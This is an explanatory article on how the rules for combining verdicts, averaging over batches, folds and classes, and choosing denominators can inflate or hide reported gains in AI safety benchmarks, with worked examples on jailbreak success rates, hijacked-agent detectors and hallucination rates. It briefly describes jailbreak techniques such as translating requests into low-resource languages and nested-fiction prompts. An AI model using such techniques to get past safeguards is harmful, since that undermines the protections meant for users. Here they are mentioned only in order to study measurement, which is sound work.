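# How Metric Aggregation Can Inflate Reported Gains in AI Safety Benchmarks

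## How a benchmark score is built from single judgements

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a procedure for scoring an AI system's responses. People use the score to judge how likely the system is to cause or permit harm. A typical test case is a request for help with a crime, which the system should refuse. Each response gets a verdict, and a set of rules combines the verdicts, often thousands of them, into one number. Developers cite such numbers to claim that a new model is safer than its predecessor, and researchers cite them to claim that a new attack or defence works better than older ones. The size of the claimed improvement depends on both the systems and the rules for combining verdicts.

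The rules for judging responses and combining those judgements into a score vary a great deal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, defining AI safety as any endeavour to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only metric was a proportion of binary outcomes, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that names like "accuracy" and "safety score" often refer to scores that come from different judges and are aggregated in different ways. For example, a "safety score" measures strict non-leakage of forbidden information in one benchmark and weighted medical safety in another.

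The claims of improvement at issue come from four kinds of benchmark:

- Refusal and jailbreak tests send a model harmful requests, either plainly or inside a jailbreak, which is a prompt crafted to get round the model's safeguards. Some also send harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much.
- Detector tests measure how well a monitoring program picks out harmful prompts, or sessions in which hidden instructions have hijacked an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools).
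- Honesty and hallucination tests measure how often a model asserts things that are false or that it has no basis for.
- Interpretability benchmarks measure whether tools for examining a model's internals find what they should. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's internal activations as a sparse sum of directions meant to be interpretable.

### From one prompt to a headline

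*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides language model evaluation into three steps: selecting the items, scoring the model on each item, and aggregating the item scores. These steps involve many decisions. Suppose a company wants to know how much a new safety filter helps its chatbot. It has two versions of the chatbot, system A without the filter and system B with it.

The company first picks 100 harmful prompts, each of which is one item. This choice affects the result, since blatant requests will produce more refusals than subtle ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose prompts for a real jailbreak benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They started from about 12,000 prompts and kept only those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve trial systems. They then ranked the remaining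 prompts by how many systems had responded safely, and two reviewers chose 24 prompts from the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories. The procedure is sensible for a jailbreak test because it leaves some safe behaviour for an attack to break, but it also means that the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified prompts partly reflects the filter.

A chatbot normally samples its words at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The company next decides to send each prompt four times, which gives 400 responses per system. It could have sent each prompt once or a hundred times, or switched the randomness off.

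A judge then marks each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model with a written rubric. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds rule-based scoring in 28 of 40 behavioural benchmarks for agents. Whoever sets up the judge also has to decide what counts as a successful attack, and there is no agreed definition. Some studies count an attack as successful if the model does not explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. Maple and colleagues give this lack of agreement as one reason they could not always reproduce the success rates in the original attack papers.

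Suppose that, in four attempts per prompt, system A is judged to give no harmful responses on 50 prompts, exactly one on 40, and four on 10. System B is judged to give none on 80 prompts, exactly one on 10, and four on 10. The evaluator must then combine the four verdicts for each prompt into one score.

| Rule for the four verdicts on an item | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
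| Mean of the four | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| Harmful if any of the four is harmful | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Harmful if most of the four are harmful | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

All three rows use the same 800 verdicts. The filter stops many of the occasional failures but none of the consistent ones, so its apparent benefit ranges from 0 to 30 points depending on the aggregation rule.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), first combines the scores from repeated attempts at each item and then combines the item scores, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. By default, it takes the mean of the repeated attempts. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the alternatives, including the most common score, the maximum, and a rule that gives an item a 1 if at least *k* attempts succeed.

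The company scores the run by averaging over its 100 items. It could instead average within each category of harm and then across categories, which Inspect also supports. The two results can differ when the categories have different sizes.

The result of a single run depends a good deal on chance, so the company repeats the whole procedure with new seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in each run. Under the mean rule, system A scores 20%, 18% and 22% in three runs, and system B scores 12.5%, 10.5% and 14.5%. The means are 20% and 12.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Comparing B's best run with A's worst would have given a difference of 11.5 points. The company can also express the 7.5 points as a relative reduction of 37.5%, which sounds larger.

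Finally, someone chooses the headline number. Inspect uses the first metric of the first score unless the user selects another. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues lead with what they call the Resilience Gap, the difference between the rates of unsafe responses with and without jailbreaks. Across eight systems, the rate rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

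### The basic metrics

Detectors need a different set of measures, because a detector can go wrong in two ways. It can miss an attack, or it can flag something harmless. A confusion matrix is the table that counts both kinds of error alongside the correct decisions. Take a test set of 100 recorded agent sessions, of which 20 contain an attack:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
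| Attack (20 sessions) | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless (80 sessions) | 8 false positives (FP) | 72 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 16 / 24 = 67% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of positive items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 16 / 20 = 80% |
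| False-positive rate | Share of negative items that the detector wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 32 / 44 = 0.73 |

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the share of attacks in the test set, which is 20% in this case.

Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that any metric reducing a confusion matrix to one number loses information. For example, if a second detector flags only 12 of the 20 attacks but raises just one false alarm, its F1 is 24 / 33, which is again 0.73. F1 therefore doesn't help an operator choose between the two detectors. An operator who must review every alarm by hand would probably prefer the second, and one guarding against a catastrophic attack would probably prefer the first.

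Most detectors actually output a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. The threshold, with the recall and false-positive rate that result, is the operating point. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

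AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (all positive–negative pairs)

If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless sessions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one attack and one harmless session. The attack scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

For jailbreaks the standard metric is the attack success rate (ASR):

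ASR = requests on which the judge finds the attack successful / all requests tested

Ten successes on 50 requests make an ASR of 20%. The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ASR is the fraction of goals met, and each goal may have been attacked many times. One-shot ASR allows one attempt per request, while best-of-*k* ASR counts a request if any of *k* attempts succeeds. In the company's table, the "mean" row estimates one-shot ASR and the "any" row gives best-of-*k* ASR for *k* = 4.

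### What the number is an estimate of

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, the exact quantity a number is meant to estimate, from the estimate, the number computed from the data. The distinction is routine in clinical trials, and Binette and Reiter (2024) proposed applying it to AI in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. In their framework, an estimand has four parts: the metric, the population it applies to, how the data are acquired and handled, and how the results are aggregated. Aggregation matters most for the company's table. Its three rows estimate three different quantities, so it makes no sense to ask which row is the most accurate.

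Even a plain average doesn't settle which quantity is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that a filter makes a chatbot safer is nearly always about the wider universe of questions.

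The source of the verdicts can also change what a score measures. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) re-examined AgentRewardBench, a benchmark with both expert and automatic labels for the same agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the expert labels, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The judge's ranking is a valid measure of which agent best satisfies GPT-4o-mini, but few readers want to know that.

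An estimate can miss its estimand through bias or through noise. Bias arises when the rule measures the wrong quantity, and it remains however much data one collects. Chouldechova and colleagues work out how an imperfect judge produces it. If α is the true success rate of an attack, then on average

measured ASR = (judge's true-positive rate × α) + (judge's false-positive rate × (1 − α))

In their example, the attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured attack success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives 0.45 + 0.15. On the second, the rates are 76% and 16%, which gives 0.38 + 0.08. The second system therefore looks 14 points safer, and testing more prompts would not remove the difference.

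Noise is the scatter that comes from having too few items, attempts or runs, and a score's standard error measures its size. System A's movement between 18% and 22% was noise. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), which treats benchmark scoring as an estimation problem, identifies using a single generation per prompt as a source of large variance. More data reduces noise, but for someone with a single dataset, noise can lead to the wrong choice of model even when the estimates are accurate on average. Binette and Reiter showed this by comparing two models for predicting house prices, using cross-validation, a standard method that tests a model on data held out from its training. The average estimate of the worse model's error was 4.00, against a true value of 4.02, and the average estimate for the better model matched the true value of 0.553 to three digits. Yet the method picked the worse model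 in about 75% of 50,000 repetitions.

Noise is as likely to raise a benchmark score as to lower it. But if a researcher runs five seeds and publishes only the best result, the reported score is biased in the researcher's favour.

### When a gain is inflated

A reported gain is inflated if it is larger than the actual difference in the quantity the claim is about, so inflation depends on how the claim is worded. If the company says that its filter reduces the share of harmful responses, 7.5 points is correct and 30 points is inflated. If it says that the filter protects against users who try four times, 30 points is correct and 7.5 points is an understatement.

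Researchers who propose an attack benefit from a generous success rule because they want a high ASR, while those who propose a defence benefit from a strict rule because they want to show that few attacks get through. The choice of rule can change the ASR greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Under a rule that looks only for refusal phrases, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). Under a language-model judge with a rubric for how specific and convincing the answer is, it succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English. An attack paper could have reported 96.0% for this method,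 and someone who put a useless filter in front of the same models could have reported that only 2.7% of attacks got past it.

Published comparisons show some evidence of this effect. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, compares each method's self-reported attack success rate with its rate when three judges must all agree. The rate drops most for methods whose original judges were more permissive, so part of the apparent gap between attacks comes from the rule for counting a success.

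A judge can be strict on one type of case and generous on another. Nguyen and colleagues also used a fine-tuned classifier, which accepted 94 of the 150 translation cases that the rubric judge almost entirely rejected. On DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested science fiction, the same classifier accepted none, while the rubric judge accepted 56. Choosing the judge with the lower average therefore does not guarantee a conservative comparison.

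Defence papers can report either the ASR that remains or how much the defence reduced it. A strict rule lowers the remaining ASR, but it may also lower the reduction. Under the "most of the four" rule, the company could advertise that only 10% of prompts defeat system B, the lowest figure in the table, although the filter achieved nothing by that rule. Under the "any" rule it would have to report 20%, but could claim a reduction of 30 points. Judge errors can also make a defence look worse. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, which raises the measured failure rate of every system that mostly behaves well. A low ASR is also easy to achieve by giving up usefulness, since a system that does nothing is what Maple and colleagues call "vacuously safe".

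## The arithmetic of averaging over batches, folds and classes

Evaluation software usually runs a test set through a model in batches, groups of items small enough to fit in memory. Benchmarks are also divided by language, category of harm or data source. An evaluator can compute a metric once over all the items, which gives a pooled score, or compute it within each group and take the mean, which gives an averaged score. The two scores are always equal for some metrics, but for others they can differ enough to make a useless detector look good.

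### When the two scores agree

The simplest case is a metric that is itself a mean over items, such as accuracy or the share of harmful responses. If group *b* has *n*<sub>b</sub> items with a mean score of *m*<sub>b</sub>, then

pooled score = Σ *n*<sub>b</sub>*m*<sub>b</sub> / Σ *n*<sub>b</sub>

This is just an average of the group means, weighted by size. A size-weighted average therefore always equals the pooled score, and a plain average equals it whenever the groups are all the same size. If the sizes differ, the gap is

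pooled − averaged = covariance of *n*<sub>b</sub> and *m*<sub>b</sub> / mean of *n*<sub>b</sub>

so the plain average goes wrong only if large groups tend to score differently from small ones. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 45 of 900 English prompts (5%) and 45 of 100 Zulu prompts (45%). The pooled rate is 9%, and the plain average of the two languages is 25%.

Weighting by size works here because the metric's denominator is the number of items. Recall's denominator is the number of positives, so recovering pooled recall means weighting each group by its positives, as noted in *Metrics Module*, the documentation of maldibatchkit, a software package for data collected at several sites. Weighting each batch by 2TP + FP + FN, the denominator of F1, recovers pooled F1, so the documentation is a little too strong in saying that no weighting of the batches recovers pooled precision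 or F1 exactly. But those weights depend on what the detector flagged, so they can't be chosen in advance, and two detectors tested on the same batches would need different weights. Explained variance, a common score for sparse autoencoders, is also a ratio, so its average over batches can differ from its pooled value.

### Batches with nothing to find

Averaging F1 over batches works worst when positives are rare, because many batches then contain none. If the detector also flags nothing in such a batch, F1 is 0/0, and the software must assign a score by convention. One convention is to assign 1, since the detector made no mistakes.

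Suppose 1,000 recorded agent sessions are split into 100 batches of 10, and 20 of the batches contain one attack each. A detector that never flags anything misses all 20 attacks, so its pooled F1 is 0. It scores 0 in the 20 batches with an attack and 1 in the 80 without one, so its F1 averaged over the batches is 0.80.

A second detector catches 10 of the attacks, which is half of them, and raises 10 false alarms. Its pooled F1 is 20 / (20 + 10 + 10) = 0.50 wherever the false alarms fall, but its averaged F1 depends on how they are spread across batches. If they fall in 10 different empty batches, each of those batches drops from 1 to 0. The detector then scores 1 on 10 batches with an attack and on 70 empty ones, so its average is 0.80, no better than that of the detector that does nothing. If all 10 false alarms fall in a single empty batch, only that batch drops to 0 and the average is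 0.89.

Other conventions give other numbers for the same decisions:

| Score | Flags nothing | 10 caught, false alarms in 10 empty batches | 10 caught, false alarms in one empty batch | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Averaged F1, undefined batches count as 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Averaged F1, undefined batches count as 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
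| Averaged F1, undefined batches left out | 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1 |

Counting undefined batches as 0 is clearly bad, since it gives a perfect detector a score of 0.20. Leaving them out is more sensible, but a false alarm in an undefined batch makes that batch defined, with a score of 0, so the average still depends on how the false alarms are spread across batches.

In this example the averaged score hides a real gain, since the second detector is 50 points better by pooled F1 but 0 or 9 points better by averaged F1. Averaging can also show a gain where there is none. Suppose the existing detector catches all 20 attacks but raises one false alarm in each of the 80 empty batches. Its pooled F1 is 40/120, or 0.33, and its averaged F1 is 0.20. Somebody who replaced it with the detector that flags nothing could report that F1 had risen from 0.20 to 0.80.

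Averaged F1 also depends on batch size. With one item per batch, and undefined batches counted as 1, every correct decision scores 1 and every error scores 0, so averaged F1 equals accuracy. With all 1,000 items in one batch, it equals pooled F1. The detector that flags nothing scores 0.98 with batches of one, 0.80 with these batches of 10, and 0 with a single batch. People normally choose a batch size to fit their hardware's memory, and that choice should not affect how safe a system looks.

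### Folds in cross-validation

The same question comes up in cross-validation, where each part of the dataset, called a fold, serves once as the test set for a classifier trained on the rest. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found researchers combining F1 over folds in three ways. Some average the F1 of each fold, some average precision and recall over the folds and compute F1 from those two averages, and some add up the counts from all folds and compute one F1 from the totals.

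They ran all three on a real text-classification task with 1,504 documents, of which 15 were positive. The classifier found 14 of the 15, but its false positives were very uneven:

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69%. Average precision is 60% and average recall is 94%, which together give an F1 of 73%. Pooling the counts gives an F1 of 58%. So a paper that used averaged precision and recall would report an F1 15 points higher than one that pooled its counts, even with the same predictions from the same classifier.

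In another of their examples, the classifier flagged nothing in a fold that contained four positives. Pooled F1 was 77%. Averaged F1 was 67% when they counted that fold as 0 and 89% when they left it out, because it was the classifier's worst fold. They warn that this can happen by accident if the software raises an error on the undefined precision and skips the fold.

To find which way of combining folds comes closest to the true F1, Forman and Scholz simulated a classifier with a known F1 and repeated a ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times. F1 computed from the pooled counts of all folds was almost unbiased. With few positives, the average of the folds' F1 scores was biased downwards if undefined folds counted as 0 and upwards if they were left out. Part of the downward bias comes from the shape of F1, which rises steeply with the first few true positives and then flattens,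 so a fold that happens to miss one positive loses more than a fold that happens to catch one more gains. Pooling avoids most of this because the total counts lie beyond the steep part of the curve, and it reduced the bias by two orders of magnitude. With 25% positives, the methods differed little.

Forman and Scholz concluded that averaged F1 penalises classifiers that sometimes flag nothing in a fold, so studies that use it will tend to favour methods that raise more false alarms. The 1,000 agent sessions had the opposite problem, because most of the batches were empty and the convention gave a perfect score for flagging nothing. The direction of the error depends on how the positives are spread over the groups and on the convention for undefined scores, so a reader who knows only that a study "averaged F1" can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

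### The pairs that AUROC loses

AUROC compares every positive item with every negative item, so it isn't a mean over items. Suppose one batch has an attack that scores 0.2 and a harmless session that scores 0.1, and another has an attack at 0.9 and a harmless session at 0.8. The attack scores higher within each batch, so both AUROCs are 1.0 and so is their average. When the batches are pooled, the attack scores higher in only three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the attack at 0.2 against the harmless session at 0.8, which come from different batches.

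An average of per-batch AUROCs never compares a positive in one batch with a negative in another. maldibatchkit's documentation describes these cross-batch pairs as "gone, not approximated", and reweighting the batches can't restore them. They are usually most of the pairs. With ten batches of identical make-up, nine-tenths of all positive–negative pairs are cross-batch. The example of 1,000 sessions has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs, of which only 180 lie within a batch, and the 80 batches with no positives have no AUROC. maldibatchkit drops such batches from the average with a warning.

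The missing comparisons matter if the operator will use one threshold for all sessions. In the example with four sessions, any threshold low enough to catch the attack scored 0.2 also flags the harmless session scored 0.8. An averaged AUROC of 1.0 would suggest a perfect detector, even though no single threshold separates the attacks from the harmless sessions.

Forman and Scholz nevertheless have a good reason to recommend averaging AUROC. Each fold in cross-validation has its own classifier, trained on slightly different data, and a score of 0.6 from one need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. On a task with 38 positives, the four folds had AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%. Pooling the scores gave 80%, mostly because two of the four classifiers had scores on visibly shifted scales. Nobody would deploy the four classifiers together, so few researchers want to know how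 their scores compare. But when a safety benchmark tests one finished detector in batches, all the scores come from the same detector, so the cross-batch pairs are legitimate evidence about it.

Pooling data from different sources can also inflate a detector's AUROC. Suppose one source has nine attacks and one harmless prompt, another has one attack and nine harmless prompts, and the detector gives 0.9 to everything from the first source and 0.1 to everything from the second. It has learned only to recognise the source. Its AUROC within each source is 0.5, the same as guessing, but its pooled AUROC is 0.90, because 81 of the 100 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt are in the right order and 18 are ties, which count as half. Benchmark builders often take attacks from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so a high pooled AUROC is worth checking within each source that has both.

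Forman and Scholz found that defaults differed even within WEKA, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. One interface pooled both F1 and AUROC, and another averaged both. Forman and Scholz recommend pooling F1 and averaging AUROC, which neither interface did. Most of the dozens of articles they looked at did not specify a method, and a reviewer of their paper had dealt with two cases in the previous year in which the choice of method had biased results upwards.

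### Two formulas with one name

Researchers also average over classes. A classifier that sorts prompts into "attack" and "harmless" has a precision, a recall and an F1 for each class, and "macro F1" is supposed to combine them so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. For *n* classes with precision *P*<sub>i</sub> and recall *R*<sub>i</sub>, they are

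averaged F1 = (1/*n*) Σ 2*P*<sub>i</sub>*R*<sub>i</sub> / (*P*<sub>i</sub> + *R*<sub>i</sub>)

F1 of averages = 2*P̄R̄* / (*P̄* + *R̄*), where *P̄* and *R̄* are the mean precision and mean recall over classes

Averaged F1 calculates F1 from each class's precision and recall, then averages the scores. The F1 of averages averages precision and recall across classes first, so high precision on one class can offset low precision on another before precision is combined with recall.

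Opitz and Burst proved three things about the two formulas:

- The F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1.
- The two are equal exactly when precision equals recall in every class.
- The gap can come as close as one likes to 0.5 if the number of classes is even, and to 0.5 − 1/(2*n*²) if it is odd. For three classes that is 0.44.

The proof rests on an exact expression for the gap:

gap = [1 / (*n* Σ(*P*<sub>x</sub> + *R*<sub>x</sub>))] × Σ<sub>x,y</sub> (*P*<sub>x</sub>*R*<sub>y</sub> − *P*<sub>y</sub>*R*<sub>x</sub>)² / ((*P*<sub>x</sub> + *R*<sub>x</sub>)(*P*<sub>y</sub> + *R*<sub>y</sub>))

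The inner sum runs over all pairs of classes, excluding any class whose precision and recall are both zero. Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the gap can't be negative. A term is large when one class has high precision and low recall and the other has the reverse. In the limit, half of the classes have precision near 1 and recall near 0, and the other half have precision near 0 and recall near 1. Every class then has an F1 near 0, but mean precision and mean recall are both near 0.5, and so is the F1 computed from them.

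One of their examples can be read as a detector tested on 100 attacks and 10,100 harmless prompts. It flags all the attacks and 10,000 of the harmless prompts, so it is right about 200 of the 10,200 prompts. For the attack class, recall is 1 and precision is about 0.01, and for the harmless class the two are swapped. Averaged F1 is 0.02, while the F1 of averages is 0.505. If the same number of errors were split evenly between the classes, both formulas would give 0.02.

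The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In two confusion matrices that Opitz and Burst compare, pushing the classifier towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. A researcher could report the same change as a five-point gain or a one-point loss, and call the metric macro F1 in both cases.

The two macro F1 formulas differ by nearly 0.5 only when errors are very lopsided, and most classifiers' errors aren't. On simulated balanced data, Opitz and Burst found differences of at most 0.8 percentage points with 4 classes and 1.7 points with 13. Random guessing on data with a 95–5 split produced a much larger gap. The highest F1 of averages in 1,000 trials was about 0.56, against about 0.41 for averaged F1. Unbalanced data is normal in attack detection, so a gain of two or three points in macro F1 means little unless the paper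 says which formula it used. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1.

Opitz's later analysis showed that even averaged F1 doesn't quite treat classes equally, because the precision of one class depends on how many items the others have. Macro recall, the plain average of each class's recall, does treat them equally. It estimates the chance that the classifier is right about a random item from a randomly chosen class.

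### An evaluation loss that fell with the batch size

A 2025 case involving evaluation loss shows how easily an average of averages can get into widely used software. Evaluation loss measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the tokens. Lower is better. Developers use it to compare models and to check whether further training has damaged one.

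A GitHub user, ba144220, reported in *Eval loss depends on batch size (with solution)* that evaluation loss changed when only the batch size changed. The user evaluated Qwen2.5-3B on 512 samples from a public training corpus, using the Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

| Batch size | Evaluation loss | Fall from batch size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.414 | – |
| 2 | 2.340 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 2.299 | 0.115 |
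| 8 | 2.298 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 2.296 | 0.118 |

The fall of 0.118 is about 5%. A team that had to run a large model at batch size 1 but could run a small one at batch size 16 would give the small model that advantage through batch size alone.

Hsu (2025) explains the cause in *How to calculate evaluation loss correctly (HF Trainer is not correct!)*. The Trainer averages the loss over the tokens in each batch, then averages over batches without weighting each by its number of tokens. Suppose one text has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. At batch size 1, the result is the average of the two text means, 3.0. At batch size 2, both texts are in the same batch, so the result is the average over all 100 tokens, 2.2. Larger batches thus move the score from weighting texts equally towards weighting tokens equally. Since the reported loss fell as batch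 size increased, the longer texts in the sample must have had a lower loss per token.

Either average would be a reasonable quantity to estimate. At intermediate batch sizes, the Trainer's figure is generally neither, and it also depends on which texts share a batch. Hsu averaged within each text first, which made the loss identical at every batch size that divided the number of samples evenly. Summing the loss over the whole dataset and dividing once by the total number of tokens would instead give every token equal weight.

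Hugging Face had already corrected the same mistake in training. In October 2024, its *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* explained that the correct loss over several batches is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens, which is "not the same as the average of the per-batch loss values". The evaluation loss seems not to have been corrected. The GitHub report had no assignee and no linked fix in November 2025, the 2026 documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, describes dividing by the number of tokens across batches only for training, and a 2026 reply in the forum thread *Train and Evaluation loss drop between epochs* still describes a loss that changes with the batch size as a known problem.

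Not every number from the Trainer has this fault. In an earlier thread, *Evaluation loss depends on batch size*, a user noticed that accuracy and recall stayed the same when the loss changed, as one would expect if the software computes accuracy and recall from the predictions for the whole test set.

### The denominator

The evaluation loss depended on whether it was averaged over texts or over tokens. Any rate requires a similar choice about which items to include in the denominator, and leaving an item out gives it a weight of zero.

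*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that models must answer from memory, without tools. The firm that runs it, Artificial Analysis, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which it defines as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate is not the share of all questions it got wrong. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A model with this rate would be wrong on about 30% of all questions if it answered half of them correctly, and on about 12% if it answered 80% correctly.

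The rate can rank two models in the opposite order to their overall error rates. Here are invented results on 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Not attempted | 8 | 36 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 12% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 13% | 37.5% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 40% |

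Model B gives twice as many wrong answers but has the lower hallucination rate. A developer could lower the rate further by making a model less useful. If model B stopped attempting 20 of the questions it now gets right, it would still give 24 wrong answers, but the denominator would grow from 60 to 80, and its hallucination rate would fall from 40% to 30%.

Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring correct answers without penalising wrong ones gives models an incentive to guess. Its metric estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which is useful for studying whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. But someone who wants to know how often a chatbot will mislead them needs the share of wrong answers among all questions, or among those the chatbot attempts. The benchmark's main measure, the AA-Omniscience Index, avoids some of this problem by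 rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and giving zero for declining.

Readers do confuse these denominators. A news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By that definition, the two figures would add up to an impossible 142%. With the correct denominator, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

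### When every group should count equally

An averaged score is the right choice if the claim is about groups. The chatbot with a 5% rate of harmful answers in English and 45% in Zulu shows why. Suppose one filter cuts the Zulu rate from 45% to 25%, and another cuts the English rate from 5% to 2%:

| | Pooled rate | Average of the two languages |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9% | 25% |
| Filter for Zulu | 7% | 15% |
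| Filter for English | 6.3% | 23.5% |

The filter for English prevents more harmful answers on this mix of prompts, so it ranks first on the pooled rate. If the developer has promised that the chatbot will be about as safe in one language as in another, the average across languages is the better measure, and the filter for Zulu scores far better on it. A developer who relied on the pooled rate could neglect Zulu almost entirely, because only a tenth of the prompts are in it.

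maldibatchkit makes equal weight per site its default for this reason, since its users want models that work at every site, including the small ones. Its documentation notes that weighting by size and weighting equally often lead to different choices of method, and suggests running both before deployment. It also offers a setting that gives the smallest site the most weight, for cases where small sites are the hardest to serve. Equal weighting has a cost, because a group with a handful of items can move the average as much as one with thousands, and the result is noisier.

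Whether to average AUROCs or pool the data depends on who sets the threshold. If each of ten companies will tune a detector to its own traffic, the average of the ten AUROCs describes the performance they will get. If the vendor ships one threshold to all ten, the pooled AUROC is more relevant because it also compares scores between companies.

These groups all exist in the world, and someone could care about each of them. Batches, however, are made by a data loader to fit a graphics card's memory. Shuffling the items into new batches doesn't change the detector's decisions, so a score that changes after a shuffle partly measures how the items were batched.

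## The arithmetic of class balance

Pooling items removes the effect of batches, but a pooled score can still depend on the share of attacks in the test set. Benchmark builders choose that share, and it is often much higher than operators will encounter. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found test sets with between 16.5% and 86.3% attacks or anomalies, although successful hijacks are probably rare in real use. Precision and F1 depend so heavily on this share that a detector can seem to improve when only the test set has changed.

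### From recall to precision

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know the chance that it is real, which is the detector's precision. Bayes' rule gives precision from recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence π. Of all sessions, a share π × recall are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π) × false-positive rate are harmless sessions that it flags. Therefore

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

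Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 monitors 10,000 sessions:

| Prevalence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 2% | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% | 0.01 |

The detector is equally good at telling attacks from harmless sessions in every row. The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

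real alarms / false alarms = (attacks / harmless sessions) × (recall / false-positive rate)

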